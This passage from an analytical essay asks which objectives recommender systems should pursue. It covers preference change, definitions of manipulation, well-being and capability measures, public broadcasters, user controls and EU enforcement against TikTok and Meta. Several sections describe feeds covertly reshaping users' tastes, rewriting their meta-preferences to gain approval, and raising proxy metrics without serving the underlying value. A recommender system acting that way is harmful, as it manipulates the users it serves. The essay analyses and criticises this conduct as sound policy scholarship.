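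A recommender can keep a user's preferences from changing without forbidding anything. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse, in which an explicit measure of something narrows people's attention to what it captures. Students who work for grades, for example, may stop noticing whether they are curious. Similarly, a feed that serves a fixed list of interests rarely shows its user anything that would reveal what the list lacks. This counts against some ways of limiting influence, such as rewarding a system for keeping tastes where they started, because that system would do well by hiding jazz from Ines.

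### Is self-determination the right test?

One critic thinks changes of value are less bad than people claim, because everyone takes on the values of each new group they join. The critic also doubts that choosing a change makes it legitimate. Someone might freely accept a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% more like a mass murderer, and then find the next pill easier to accept. Ammann can reply that a legitimate change may still be bad, just as a fair election can produce a bad government. This reply is consistent, but it means a company can't defend a feed merely by showing that its users stayed in control.

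Another objection, about the ability to stop, is that some good changes may require commitment, just as crossing a rope bridge may be worthwhile even if stopping halfway would be dangerous. Ammann concedes that the test rules out some good changes, even pressing a button that would make everyone in the world peaceful. She accepts this because abandoning the test could lead to much worse outcomes.

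A more basic objection is that people's ultimate values should never change, and that apparent changes in them are only changes in the means of achieving them. Like Stigler and Becker's theory of stable tastes, this view would give a recommender a fixed standard. But the critic who raises it grants that real people are too inconsistent to have such values, so a company would have nothing definite to aim at.

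Other critics point out that powerful people have always shaped values for their own ends, as when leaders stir up nationalism. Users' existing tastes may therefore fail the same test as the tastes a feed gives them. Ammann agrees that nobody starts from a neutral position.

### Scoring the change itself

If self-determination matters, one could ask people which changes to their preferences they want. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) distinguishes several possible answers. People can dislike a preference they have now, or have a preference about their future preferences. For example, one of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them. People can also have a preference about what changes them. Franklin and colleagues call this last kind a preference-change preference, and argue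 that it matters even when the person welcomes the result.

To represent such preferences in the changing-reward model, one could add a function

M_θ(θ′, c)

for the score that a person with way of scoring θ gives to acquiring way of scoring θ′ through process c. Suppose that before the change, Theo would have scored learning to love jazz by exploring it at 3, and being worn down into loving it at −4, with 0 for staying as he was. The two routes lead to the same tastes, so only a score that includes c can separate them.

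M can be used in two ways. Adding it to the real-time objective gives

U = the sum over all steps of R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + M_θₜ(θₜ₊₁, cₜ)

In the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, converting him and keeping him converted scored 90H − 200 more than doing nothing over H steps. If original Bob scores being converted at −200, the difference becomes 90H − 400, which is negative for up to four steps and positive from the fifth. Over enough steps, the high scores Bob gives after being converted outweigh any single penalty, however large.

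Alternatively, M can be a condition, so that the system may cause a change only if M is at least 0. Because Bob objects, the system then may not change him at any horizon. Diana, the woman on the couch, has the same rewards as Bob, but the condition can allow her change if she would like to become someone who exercises. She might still hate being nudged, in which case her M would be negative for nudging and positive for some other method, such as a friend's invitation.

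Economists often explain why someone restricts her own future choices by imagining two selves, such as a morning self who blocks a video app and an evening self who wants to watch. In *Coping Rationally with Unpreferred Preferences*, the economist David George (1998) argues that this justifies the block only if the evening self clearly can't act rationally. If she can, the model provides no reason to favor the morning self. George instead describes one person who wants to watch but would rather not want to. A critic replied that this description doesn't explain why she has the conflict or give her tactics for resolving it.

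George (2001), in *Unpreferred Preferences*, also explains why markets might neglect such wishes. People have no recognised property rights in their own preferences, so markets too often change people for the worse by their own judgement, and too rarely for the better. Suppose wearing Theo down earns the app $2, and he would have paid $5 to avoid it. If the app had to buy his permission, it would leave him alone. Since it doesn't have to, his loss doesn't reduce its profit.

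Ashton and Franklin suggest finding out what users think of a change by asking for consent in advance, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. A system could also tell a user that she seems to like 1970s musicals and ask whether that fits her broader preferences. But a single recommendation hardly changes anyone, so a useful question would cover the next six months, and the company would need to predict how the feed will change her over that period. The company also should not help with every change a user wants, since a woman with an eating disorder may want to lose her appetite.

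### What would make it manipulation

Theo might complain that the app manipulated him. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four elements in existing definitions of manipulation: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. We would need different evidence to show each of these in a feed.

| Element | What a researcher could check | Main difficulty |
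|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Whether changing users can raise the system's reward | The system may never act on the incentive |
| Intent | Whether the system adapts its choices when simulated users respond differently | Researchers disagree about what counts as planning |
| Covertness | Whether users know how the feed is trying to change them | Questions can lead people to the answer, and engineers may not know either |
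| Harm | Whether users are worse off than they would otherwise have been | It requires a baseline and a view of what is good for people |

Outsiders can rarely check any of these without the company's help, and a company has little reason to help prove that it manipulates people.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. A system can have intent in this sense without being conscious. If a definition of manipulation didn't require intent, it would cover a recommender that once did something covert and harmful while trying out items at random. A definition that left out harm might cover all deliberate influence, including a program that orders maths exercises to help pupils learn.

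Covertness is more contested. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. When people know about an influence, they classify it as persuasion if the people accept it and as coercion if they don't. Franklin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ben Colburn's argument that covertness matters because someone who doesn't know what gave her a preference can't correctly understand why she has it.

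Ashton and Franklin hold that people can be manipulated even when they know how the manipulation works. For example, a woman may know that autoplay exists to keep her watching, wish it didn't, and watch anyway. The influence isn't covert, and it isn't coercion on the definition that Carroll, Chan and colleagues cite, because coercion leaves someone only one acceptable option and she can close the app. Ashton and Franklin seem to be right that she can still be manipulated.

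*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) instead defines manipulation as influence that exploits vulnerabilities in how people make judgements, and describes it as often covert. This definition covers autoplay, and arguably also Theo's case, where the influence worked because he was weary. It may be too broad, though. Graphic warnings about smoking use fear and give most smokers no new information, yet Carroll, Chan and colleagues don't find them clearly manipulative.

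### Coherence, accuracy and open options

Besides an influence budget, Kanwal and Tran propose four limits on how a system may change people. They call the limits meta-preferences, although these are rules for the system and needn't match what a given user wants.

**Inner coherence** limits conflict between a person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. Write D(t) for the disagreement between these layers at step t, and γ for a discount on later steps. A policy must satisfy

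D(0) + γD(1) + γ²D(2) + … ≤ ε

where ε is the amount of conflict allowed. This counts against a feed that keeps a man up until two when he values his health. But the feed could also comply by teaching him not to care about his health, since the formula doesn't specify which layer should give way. A strict limit would also stop Daniel, who wants to love jazz and is bored by it until he succeeds. To measure D, a platform would have to compare what people click with the goals and values they report, and a feed can affect both.

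**Reflective endorsement** limits how dissatisfied people are when they look back at the end, so it has the weaknesses of any standard based on approval in hindsight.

**Epistemic integrity** requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind someone's preferences don't grow. For each such belief b,

expected error in b at the next step ≤ error in b now

A feed that wrongly convinced a poker fan he could make a living at the game would break this rule. Researchers could test for such violations fairly well by quizzing people about the odds before and after they use the feed, because the right answers don't depend on anyone's tastes. However, the rule doesn't help in Theo's case, because he has no false beliefs about jazz.

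**Empowerment** means keeping a person's options open when the system is unsure what she wants. Kanwal and Tran give no formula, but note that researchers often measure it by how much information a person's actions carry about what happens next. If a user has four buttons that lead to four different feeds, and is equally likely to press any of them, her choice carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If all four lead to the same feed, it carries 0. The measure would detect fake controls, but when the controls work, the score depends on how she uses them. If it is instead calculated from what she could do, it stays at 2 bits even when the feed has removed any wish to press another button. Kanwal and Tran say that empowerment should also cover flexibility in beliefs and preferences, which is harder to measure.

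### When the system changes the meta-preferences

A recommender might bypass a user's meta-preferences by changing them. Ashton and Franklin concede this and say that nobody knows how easy it would be. For example, if Theo's feed filled up with posts about the joy of letting an algorithm choose your taste, his score for being worn down might rise from −4 to 2, and the app would then have his approval to wear him down.

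A designer could require Theo to approve changes to his meta-preferences too. His approval would depend on a third-order preference, which the feed could change first. However many levels the designer checks, the feed could still change the next one up.

Frankfurt thought a person could end such a series by identifying decisively with a desire, so that no question remains about higher levels. The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that higher-order desires are still just desires, and that their level gives them no special authority. A feed adds a further problem, because it may have encouraged the user to identify decisively with the desire.

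One formal solution is to have Theo's initial self score the whole path in advance, including any changes to his meta-preferences. The app then gains nothing by changing how he will later judge it. But this gives his initial self complete authority, and the same rule would keep Bob a conspiracy theorist if he started as one.

Ashton and Franklin say that meta-preferences are more stable than preferences. A nearby burger bar may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change that too. They support the general claim by citing Pettigrew's philosophical work on changing selves, but do not measure how fast meta-preferences change on a feed. If they are right, a company could judge this month's changes by the meta-preferences users reported last year. But people use the same feed for years, so slow changes can still add up, and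 they are easier to miss. If Theo's score rises from −4 by half a point a month, it reaches 0 after eight months.

A better reply is to judge the change by whether people can still revise their preferences, whatever they now think of them. Ammann's emphasis on being able to change course suggests this standard, as does Rawls's interest in being able to revise one's aims. A feed can't meet it just by making users content. Researchers could check whether users of feeds A and B know of alternatives, whether they can stop using the feed for a month when they decide to, and whether their tastes respond when they try something else.

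The standard still needs limits, because marriage, faith and mastering a craft all make people less ready to revise their aims, and many of them consider that a gain. The standard also isn't based on what users want. A man who is happy with his feed may not care whether he could come to like anything else. Telling him he has lost something means appealing to a good he doesn't currently value, so the argument can't be based on his meta-preferences.

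## Objectives based on well-being, capabilities or public purpose

On another view, some things are good for people whether or not they currently want them. Health, knowledge, friendship and freedom are common candidates. If that is right, a company can compare feeds A and B by how much of these goods the users of each feed end up with, even though each group prefers its own feed.

The company then has to say which goods it means and how it will measure them. Stray and colleagues list 31 values that a recommender might serve. They merged several earlier lists, including one from the BBC's research on its users, and revised the result after consulting about 40 people from companies, universities, media and civil society. They suggest indicators for each value but don't rank the values. The indicators in this table are theirs, and the last column gives a hypothetical way for a feed to raise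 each indicator without serving the value.

| Value | Indicator | How a feed could raise it emptily |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | Agreement with "The conditions of my life are excellent" | It lowers what people expect from life |
| Knowledge | News quizzes | It drills people on the facts in the quiz |
| Control | Agreement with "I feel in control of my news feed" | The company adds settings that do nothing |
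| Civic engagement | Voter turnout | It frightens people about the other side |
| Tradition | Share of locally produced content | It fills up with cheap local game shows |

### Measured well-being

Psychologists measure well-being with questionnaires. Some ask people to judge their lives as a whole, as in the first row of the table. Others ask which emotions they have felt over the past week, or whether they woke up feeling rested. People judge their lives partly by what they want from life, so a feed that changes what they want can change their judgment. Whether they woke up feeling rested depends much less on what they want.

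Platforms already train models to predict how users would answer a survey. Stray and colleagues favour making such predictions part of the objective:

score(u, i) = engagement score + λz(u, i)

Here z(u, i) is the predicted effect of item i on user u's answer, and λ is the weight on well-being. Predicting this effect is fairly easy when the question is whether a post was worth the user's time, but much harder when the question is about the user's whole life, because one post hardly affects the answer.

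Suppose a new ranking raises life satisfaction by 0.02 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a company would need about 39,000 answers from each of two groups. The number rises with the square of how small the effect is, so if a single post has a thousandth of that effect, the company would need about 39 billion answers per group. It can test a whole ranking against well-being, but it can't find out post by post what helps. (For comparison, Stray and colleagues cite a longitudinal study that linked social media use to a drop of 5–8% of a standard deviation in self-reported mental health.)

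A model can estimate well-being from correlations, but these may be misleading. People who watch gardening videos might report happier lives because many of them are retired and own a garden. A recommender that maximised predicted well-being could then show gardening videos to overworked tenants, even if watching them would not make the tenants happier.

*Position* (2026), a paper on training language models for users' well-being, proposes asking volunteers how they are doing days or weeks after they use a system. Developers would at first use the answers only to evaluate the system and would train on them after validating the measure, an order that also makes sense for feeds.

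A company might instead keep its engagement objective and run occasional campaigns for healthier content. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a temporary campaign seems to have backfired. People's responses to the changed content gave the recommender new data, and its later updates reversed the campaign's intended effect. For example, if people click less when a campaign shows them calmer videos, the recommender may learn to show fewer calm videos than before. The paper leaves the effect on users' well-being to future research, but the reversal is a reason to include well-being in the objective or to set a lasting limit on how far later updates may reduce it.

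### Getting used to less

Reported well-being can adapt, just as preferences can. For example, a woman's satisfaction with her social life might equal the number of evenings a month she spends with friends minus the number she expects.

| | Evenings with friends | Evenings she expects | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before joining the feed | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| After a month | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| After a year | 1 | 1 | 0 |

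A survey after one month would detect a loss that a survey after a year would not, because by then people would have lowered their expectations. Platforms still have good reasons to wait, since some harms take time to appear.

Her answer after a year may be accurate. If well-being is only how satisfied people feel, she has recovered. Someone who thinks she is still missing something must count friendship as good in itself. The economist Amartya Sen similarly argued that people deprived by poverty for a long time often learn to be content with little.

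### What people are able to do and be

Sen proposed judging people's situations by their capabilities. In his terms, a person's functionings are the things she does or is, such as being well nourished or taking part in local politics, and her capability is the range of functionings open to her. In his best-known example, a person who is fasting and a person who is starving may be equally undernourished, but only the person fasting could choose to eat.

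In Sen's notation, x is a bundle of goods, c(x) is the set of useful characteristics those goods have, and f is one way that a person can use them. Her capability set is then

Q = {f(c(x)), for every bundle x open to her and every way f that she can use it}

Two people with the same feed can have different capabilities, because f differs between them. Written local news helps a sighted reader follow a council election but may not help a blind reader whose phone can't read it aloud. This is one reason Sen preferred capabilities to Rawls's primary goods. *From Utility to Capability* (2022), a paper about privacy tools, warns that formulas like this may lose the capability approach's attention to context, diversity and choice.

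The philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed a version in which capabilities are freedoms that a person, in a line that *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) quotes, "may or may not exercise". She also holds that taking away a central capability violates human dignity, as *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) explains. That suggests using capabilities as floors, which no amount of engagement can buy off:

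maximise engagement, subject to Kⱼ ≥ kⱼ for every capability j

Kⱼ is the share of users who have capability j to an adequate degree, and kⱼ is the lowest share the company will accept. For a news feed, one capability might be finding a reliable account of a local election within five minutes.

Usage logs are a poor guide to Kⱼ because they record what people did, not what they could have done. Someone who never reads about the council may be unable to find the coverage or may not care. Researchers could ask a sample of users to find the coverage and see how many succeed. Asking users whether they feel able to find it is less reliable. In a 2018 experiment that Stray and colleagues describe, people were more satisfied with a feed when they had controls over it, even though the controls had random effects.

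The company also has to decide which capabilities to include. According to *Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020), Sen has repeatedly declined to endorse a fixed list, while Nussbaum proposes ten capabilities. One of them is practical reason, the ability to form and reflect on one's own idea of a good life. If a company follows Sen and lets the people affected draw up the list, they may not agree on one.

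### A public purpose

A public broadcaster can start its list of goods from its existing mission. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inform Educate Entertain...and Recommend* (2022) describes public service media as independent organisations with a mission to inform, educate and entertain. The BBC's *Recommenders with values* treats recommendations as editorial choices at scale, so the same mission governs them. In 2019 James Purnell, then the BBC's director of radio and education, announced plans for a "public service algorithm". RadioToday's *James Purnell* (2019) reports that it would take account of the BBC's values as well as listeners' existing tastes, and Press Gazette quotes him saying that it would surprise people and direct them to different points of view.

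A recommender can include a public purpose in its scores by rating how well each item serves it. Stray and colleagues report that Sweden's public broadcaster asks editors to rate each story for importance, public service value and lifespan. A recommender can add such a rating to its prediction of what a particular listener will play. The rating is likely to err by reflecting the editors' tastes.

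Variety is different because it belongs to a whole page. One simple measure is

D = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

where p₁ is the share of items in the first category, and so on. Imagine two pages, one with only entertainment and the other split equally between education, information, culture and entertainment. The first has D = 0 and an average predicted engagement of 0.30, and the second has D = 0.75 and 0.24. If the broadcaster adds λD to engagement, the mixed page wins when λ is above 0.08. Choosing λ means deciding how much engagement variety is worth, and "offer a varied culture" doesn't supply a number.

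Grün (2023) describes how the German broadcaster ZDF turned its legal remit into four measures:

- **Coverage**: how much of the catalogue the recommender uses
- **Novelty**: how often it recommends niche programmes
- **Diversity**: how varied its recommendations are
- **Serendipity**: how often it goes beyond a viewer's known interests

ZDF tested a bandit algorithm on a row of newly available programmes, replacing manual curation by editors at its channel ZDFinfo. Engineers usually tolerate some exploration in such algorithms because it improves later predictions. At ZDF, exploration was also a way to raise the public-service measures directly.

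On one of the largest German public-service video platforms, personalised recommendations overrepresented education and entertainment, so information, culture or both were underrepresented. Editors' recommendations favoured entertainment, so returning to them wouldn't guarantee a better balance. These results cover only what the platform recommended and don't show whether anyone learned anything.

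*Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025), which describes a test at a news publisher, uses topic diversity as an indicator of how well informed readers are. But topic diversity measures what readers see, which is easy to confuse with what they know. A reader who skims one story on each of eight topics would score well and might still know little about any of them.

"Diversity" also has several meanings. *Diversity of What?* (2024) sets out four models by the media scholar Natali Helberger. Roughly, a liberal recommender helps people follow their own interests, a deliberative one exposes them to opposing views, a participatory one equips them to take part in public life, and a critical one gives space to marginalised voices. A single metric can't serve all four aims. The paper finds that few organisations have built recommenders that reflect diversity as a value,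 partly because the usual metrics differ so much from journalists' ideas of diversity.

Public broadcasters also have to compete for audiences, because even varied recommendations can't inform or educate people who have left for Netflix. Iordache, Martin and Johnson (2025), in *Public service algorithms*, describe the BBC and the Flemish broadcaster VRT as balancing their public mission against market pressure.

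### Recording why people value things

Some researchers think much of this proxy error comes from describing people's values too thinly. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) describe a chain that loses some of what the user cares about at each step: the user wants meaningful connection, the recommender measures engagement, the company counts daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue.

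One proposal is to use "thick models of value", structured descriptions of what people value and why, which keep values separate from passing tastes and addictions. A preference ranking might record only that a woman scrolled instead of phoning her sister. A thick model could record that she values closeness to her family, which for her means talking about what worries them, and that it matters because they have relied on each other since childhood. Under this model, a hundred likes on her sister's photos would count for very little because they don't involve that kind of talk.

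Edelman and colleagues say that this imposes no particular vision of flourishing, and compare it to grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without determining what anyone says. The comparison is only partly convincing, because deciding that compulsive scrolling doesn't express a value is already a judgement about what is good for people, even if few would dispute it. But they can fairly reply that economists make the same judgement when they set aside choices made under addiction, since a preference ranking doesn't show which choices to set aside.

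Thick values can change too. After a year on a feed, the woman may sincerely describe closeness as swapping jokes in a group chat. Edelman and colleagues want their models to separate changes that people would endorse on reflection from drift caused by pressure or manipulation, which again raises the problem of judging how a preference was changed. They say the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

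In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) considers a future economy in which AI can do much of the valuable cognitive work. Ruan relies less on describing what each person values, and measures value by how much something adds to people's lasting capabilities, compared with a credible baseline. Ruan argues that satisfying a want that a system induced differs from serving an informed commitment that the person can revise. On this view, people should have meaningful options, understand the consequences, be able to refuse or leave, be able to revise their ends, and have a say in governing the systems that shape their choices.

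Ruan deliberately gives no equations, because somebody must first decide whose lives count, over what period and against which baseline. The theory does allow trade-offs above agreed minimum levels, where gains in one area may offset losses in another, but more entertainment can't make up for destroying a community's basic health. For a recommender, the theory is more like a list of conditions than a quantity that engineers could maximise.

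### Paternalism

The obvious objection to all these proposals is that they let a company override people for their own good. The company may be wrong about what is good for them, and it may have no right to impose its view even when it is correct.

This objection is strongest when users have a settled preference. Before launch, newcomers may have no preference between feeds A and B, and each feed would teach them to prefer it. If the company chooses B because its users sleep better, it overrides no one's preference. If it ignored sleep, it would still have to pick a feed, and its choice would still shape users' tastes. If the company had launched A instead, users would prefer A after a year, and moving them to B would need a much stronger justification.

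Recommenders can also promote some goods without restricting users' choice much. A broadcaster that puts an opera next to the football still lets people watch the football, though the opera takes up a place on the page.

Disagreement about what makes a life good is hard to avoid. A hermit and a socialite won't agree on how much time people should spend with friends, and an objective that rewards evenings out would favour the socialite. They could still agree that a feed shouldn't make it difficult to keep friends. The hermit only has to accept that the option matters, perhaps because he might change his mind or because other people want it. Protecting people's ability to choose therefore requires less agreement than promoting one way of life.

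A company that tries to protect its users' options still has to judge which ones matter most, because it cannot protect them all equally. The philosopher Charles Taylor pointed out that communist Albania, which had banned religion, probably restricted its citizens less often than Britain did if one counted traffic lights. We can explain why Albanians were less free only by judging that worship matters more than crossing a junction without stopping. Believers and atheists can both accept that judgement, and people with very different tastes could likewise agree that being able to leave a feed matters more than being able to change its colour scheme.

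In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2025) suggests explaining recommendations to users, another protection that doesn't require a shared idea of the good life. Brown argues that recommendations can help people understand themselves by prompting them to question who they are, but that unexplained recommendations may lead them to false conclusions. A man whose feed fills with poker might decide that he is a gambler at heart. If the feed showed that the recommendations came from a poker video he had once let run while he cooked dinner, he could dismiss the idea.

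This reply doesn't remove paternalism altogether. For the woman with an eating disorder, the option to watch dieting videos may threaten her health, and with it her ability to work, study or see friends. Someone who cares about her capabilities has a reason to restrict that option to protect her other capabilities, even if she objects. This is a narrower reason for overruling her than thinking she has bad taste in videos.

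## Letting users, citizens or regulators decide

Restricting dieting videos might be good for the woman with an eating disorder, but somebody would still need the authority to do it. Proceduralists first ask who should have that authority. They hold that an objective is justified by who chose it and how, whatever it contains.

Rawls gives an example where this seems right. If people gamble freely and nobody cheats, the result is fair, whoever wins. A criminal trial is different, because the defendant's guilt doesn't depend on the trial, so a fair trial can still convict an innocent man. If the choice between feeds A and B is only a matter of taste, it is like gambling, and choosing fairly may be all the justification a company can have. If feed A also makes its users lose sleep, the choice is more like a trial, and voters could choose A fairly and still be wrong.

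A real choice also differs from the hypothetical agreements of social contract theory. What people would accept behind a veil of ignorance does not depend on whether anyone holds a vote. Proceduralists, however, think the vote itself changes what a company may do, so it matters to them whether the voters had alternatives and whether the company had to follow the result.

### Consent to terms

Everyone with an account has accepted the platform's terms, but that is a poor defence of the company's objective unless they knew how the feed would affect them and could easily have refused. Few people read the terms, and refusing them can mean losing touch with friends. Some users are also too young to consent. Kaley, the plaintiff in a 2026 trial against Meta and YouTube, started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, according to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social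 media addiction trial*.

Users may also not know which version of a platform they have accepted. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, describes an internal TikTok review about a control group of roughly 10% of users. TikTok withheld design changes from this group that were meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. A company needs comparison groups to find out whether a change works, but users who accept a general clause about improving the service have hardly agreed to go without a safety feature.

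A platform could ask for consent more honestly, for example by telling new users that after a year they will probably prefer its feed to the one they would choose today. Someone who accepts that has agreed to the change in her tastes, at least in general terms. The company would still decide what to offer people who decline.

### Feed settings

Settings let users keep making choices after they join. In 2025 TikTok introduced sliders for how often various topics appear. That December, Instagram began showing users the interests it had inferred from their activity in Reels, its short-video feed, and letting them ask for more or less of each. In February 2026 Threads, Meta's text-based network, added "Dear Algo". A user writes a public post asking for more or less of something, and the request changes her feed for three days.

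These controls change the subjects in a feed but not its objective. A user who asks for more jazz may get the jazz videos she is most likely to keep watching.

Companies rarely publish how many people use such controls. Most platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop reported a few percent, but the share can be higher. In *Letting Users Choose Recommender Algorithms* (2015), Michael Ekstrand and colleagues let users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, switch between several algorithms, and 25% did. Most of them tried a few and settled on one. But people who join a site to rate films probably care more about its algorithm than casual TikTok users care about TikTok's.

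If 3% of users change a setting, the other 97% haven't necessarily chosen the default. They may like it, not know about the setting, or expect it to do nothing. The company has still chosen the objective for them, so it needs some other justification for the default.

User controls can also be ineffective. In November 2026 the European Commission, which enforces EU law against the largest platforms, issued preliminary findings about TikTok's "For You" feed. Martin reports that the Commission believes refreshing the feed helps only briefly and tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. According to Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations*, the Commission thinks this happens because the algorithm puts viewing time ahead of users' stated wish to see less of something. TikTok called the findings inaccurate and said it gives users "direct and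 intuitive control", according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. Settling this dispute would require measuring what people see in the weeks after they use these controls.

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) makes similar complaints about tools for limiting time on the app. Users can easily dismiss the screen-time reminders, and parental controls take time and skill to set up.

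### Somebody else's ranking

Users would have more power if they could choose who ranks the posts they see. In *Digital Humanism and Norms in Recommender Systems*, Prem, Neidhardt and colleagues (2023) want to separate personalisation from the service that supplies the content. Users would own the model of their preferences and could correct it or take it to another service. Bluesky, a social network, already lets anyone build a feed that others can subscribe to. On such a network, a clinic could offer a feed without dieting videos, and the woman with an eating disorder could choose it without anyone overruling her.

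Letting users choose between feeds from different builders gives them a choice of objectives as well as topics. It doesn't guarantee better objectives, since a feed builder who earns a living from advertising has the same reason to maximise engagement as a platform does.

If a user moves to a new feed and takes the model of her preferences with her, the new feed will start by showing her what the old one led her to like. That is convenient if she left because the old app was slow, but unhelpful if she left because she disliked the old feed's influence on her. She should therefore be able to switch feeds without transferring the model.

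### Votes and panels

Some decisions have to be made collectively rather than by each user, because one person's feed affects other people. If a platform rewards insults, for instance, the people insulted can't escape them by changing their own settings.

From 2009, Facebook let users vote on a proposed change to its governing documents if the proposal drew more than 7,000 comments. The result was binding if at least 30% of active users voted. In November 2012 Facebook proposed policy changes that included abolishing the voting system, and enough users commented to force a week-long vote in December. About 669,000 people voted, and 88% of them opposed the changes. Facebook had around a billion users, so turnout was under 0.1%, and a binding result would have needed some 300 million votes. Facebook treated the result as advisory and adopted the changes.

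The low turnout doesn't show that users were content. One vote among a billion makes no difference, so few people had a reason to study the documents. The 30% threshold also gave the company the final say in practice, although the rule appeared to transfer power to users.

Citizens' panels try to solve the turnout problem by asking a small, roughly representative group to read briefings, question experts and discuss an issue before answering. In 2022 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran an online forum of this kind on bullying and harassment in virtual reality, with more than 6,000 people from 32 countries. Members had a much better reason to pay attention than Facebook's voters did. But Meta chose the question and didn't have to act on the answers. A panel also can't justify the engagement objective if it isn't allowed to discuss it.

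In WeBuildAI, a method that Min Kyung Lee and colleagues published in 2019, people help design the algorithm. Lee's team tried it with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh that passes surplus food from shops to organisations that need it. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's employees took part. The algorithm had to weigh travel distance against need.

1. Each participant compared pairs of possible recipients and said which should get a donation, or wrote a scoring rule directly.
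2. The researchers turned the comparisons into a model of that person's views. Participants looked at their models and chose the version that represented them best.
3. When a donation came in, every participant's model ranked the recipients, and a voting rule combined the rankings.
4. The charity's dispatcher saw the recipients at the top of the combined list and made the decision.

The participants decided how to weigh distance against need, while the charity kept control of each delivery. Lee and colleagues found that the method made the procedure fairer and improved the distribution of the food.

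For a feed, participants could compare whole pages of posts, and models of their preferences could vote on the weights for replies, likes and reports. This would be harder than sharing out food, because a feed can change what its users want, while a food delivery doesn't much alter what a volunteer thinks is fair. The designers would have to decide how often to update the models. An update would include what a participant has learned since the last one, but also any influence the feed has had on them.

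*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* proposes collective input at every stage of an AI system's development: whether to build it, which data to collect, how to label them, what to train for, and how to adjust its behaviour in use. Early input matters for recommenders because a panel that can only set the weight on replies has no say over a platform's decision to log replies but not, for example, whether people slept. The proposal allows that advocacy groups or regulators might represent people who lack the expertise, and that some groups might deserve more weight at some stages.

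Who sets those weights is a political question, and the paper argues that people should answer it democratically, for instance through a council with expert advisers. Somebody then has to choose the council. Existing democracies have the same problem and usually manage it by relying on institutions that people already accept. A platform has no such institutions, which is one reason to consider legal regulation.

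### What European law requires

The EU's main law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act (DSA), has applied in full since February 2024. Several of its duties concern recommenders:

- **Ranking parameters.** A platform's terms must set out, in plain language, the main parameters of its recommender, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options users have to change them.
- **A feed without profiling.** Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user.
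- **Risk assessment.** At least once a year, these large platforms must assess the risks that their design creates, for example to elections, children, and physical and mental well-being. They must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks.
- **Protection of minors.** Platforms open to minors, except the smallest, must keep them safe. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*, notes that the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest adapting recommenders to reduce exposure to harmful content.

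The first two duties support user choice, but a platform could meet both and still maximise watch time for everyone who keeps the default. The interface can also undo a user's choice. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop returning Dutch users to the profiled feed after they had opted out of it. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom brought the case, and Meta said it would appeal.

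Risk assessment gives the Commission more power over the objective, and in 2026 it began to use it.

| Preliminary finding | Platform | Features at issue |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications, personalised recommendations |
| July 2026 | Instagram and Facebook | The same kinds of feature |
| November 2026 | TikTok | A "For You" feed that keeps repeating a theme |

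The details of the Meta case come from MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026). In *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*, Isola (2026) points out that "addictive design" still has no precise definition. Isola suggests understanding it as configuring a whole service to keep people using it, partly through unpredictable rewards like those of a slot machine.

In the November case, the Commission focused on videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules. A video about what somebody eats in a day may be harmless on its own but harmful when a user sees hundreds in a row. Martin reports that investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, and that officials described the case as addressing a business model. The officials suggest, among other changes, relying more on users' explicit preferences and no longer using viewing time to select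 videos.

The Commission is making a judgement about objectives when it tells a company to trust stated preferences over revealed ones. A proceduralist can defend its authority, since elected politicians passed the law and courts can review the decision. But the law refers only to risks and effective measures, so officials worked out the rest. They also keep some of their testing methods secret to stop platforms gaming them, which makes it harder for the public to judge the evidence.

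None of the three findings is final, and the companies can contest them. By early December 2026 the Commission had made 20 preliminary findings under the DSA and fined three companies, Temu, AliExpress and X, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. It had not fined TikTok or Meta for addictive design. If the Commission confirms its findings against TikTok, it could fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

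The Commission's proposed KIDS Act of September 2026 would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Mondaq's *EU KIDS Act Would Restrict Social Media Platforms' Access To Children* adds that minors would get recommenders they can "control, tune and reset", and that the largest platforms would have to submit compliance plans to an independent auditor. Much would depend on how regulators interpret "solely". A platform could meet the literal requirement by giving survey answers 1% of the weight and engagement the other 99%, which would barely change its recommendations.

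### American juries and states

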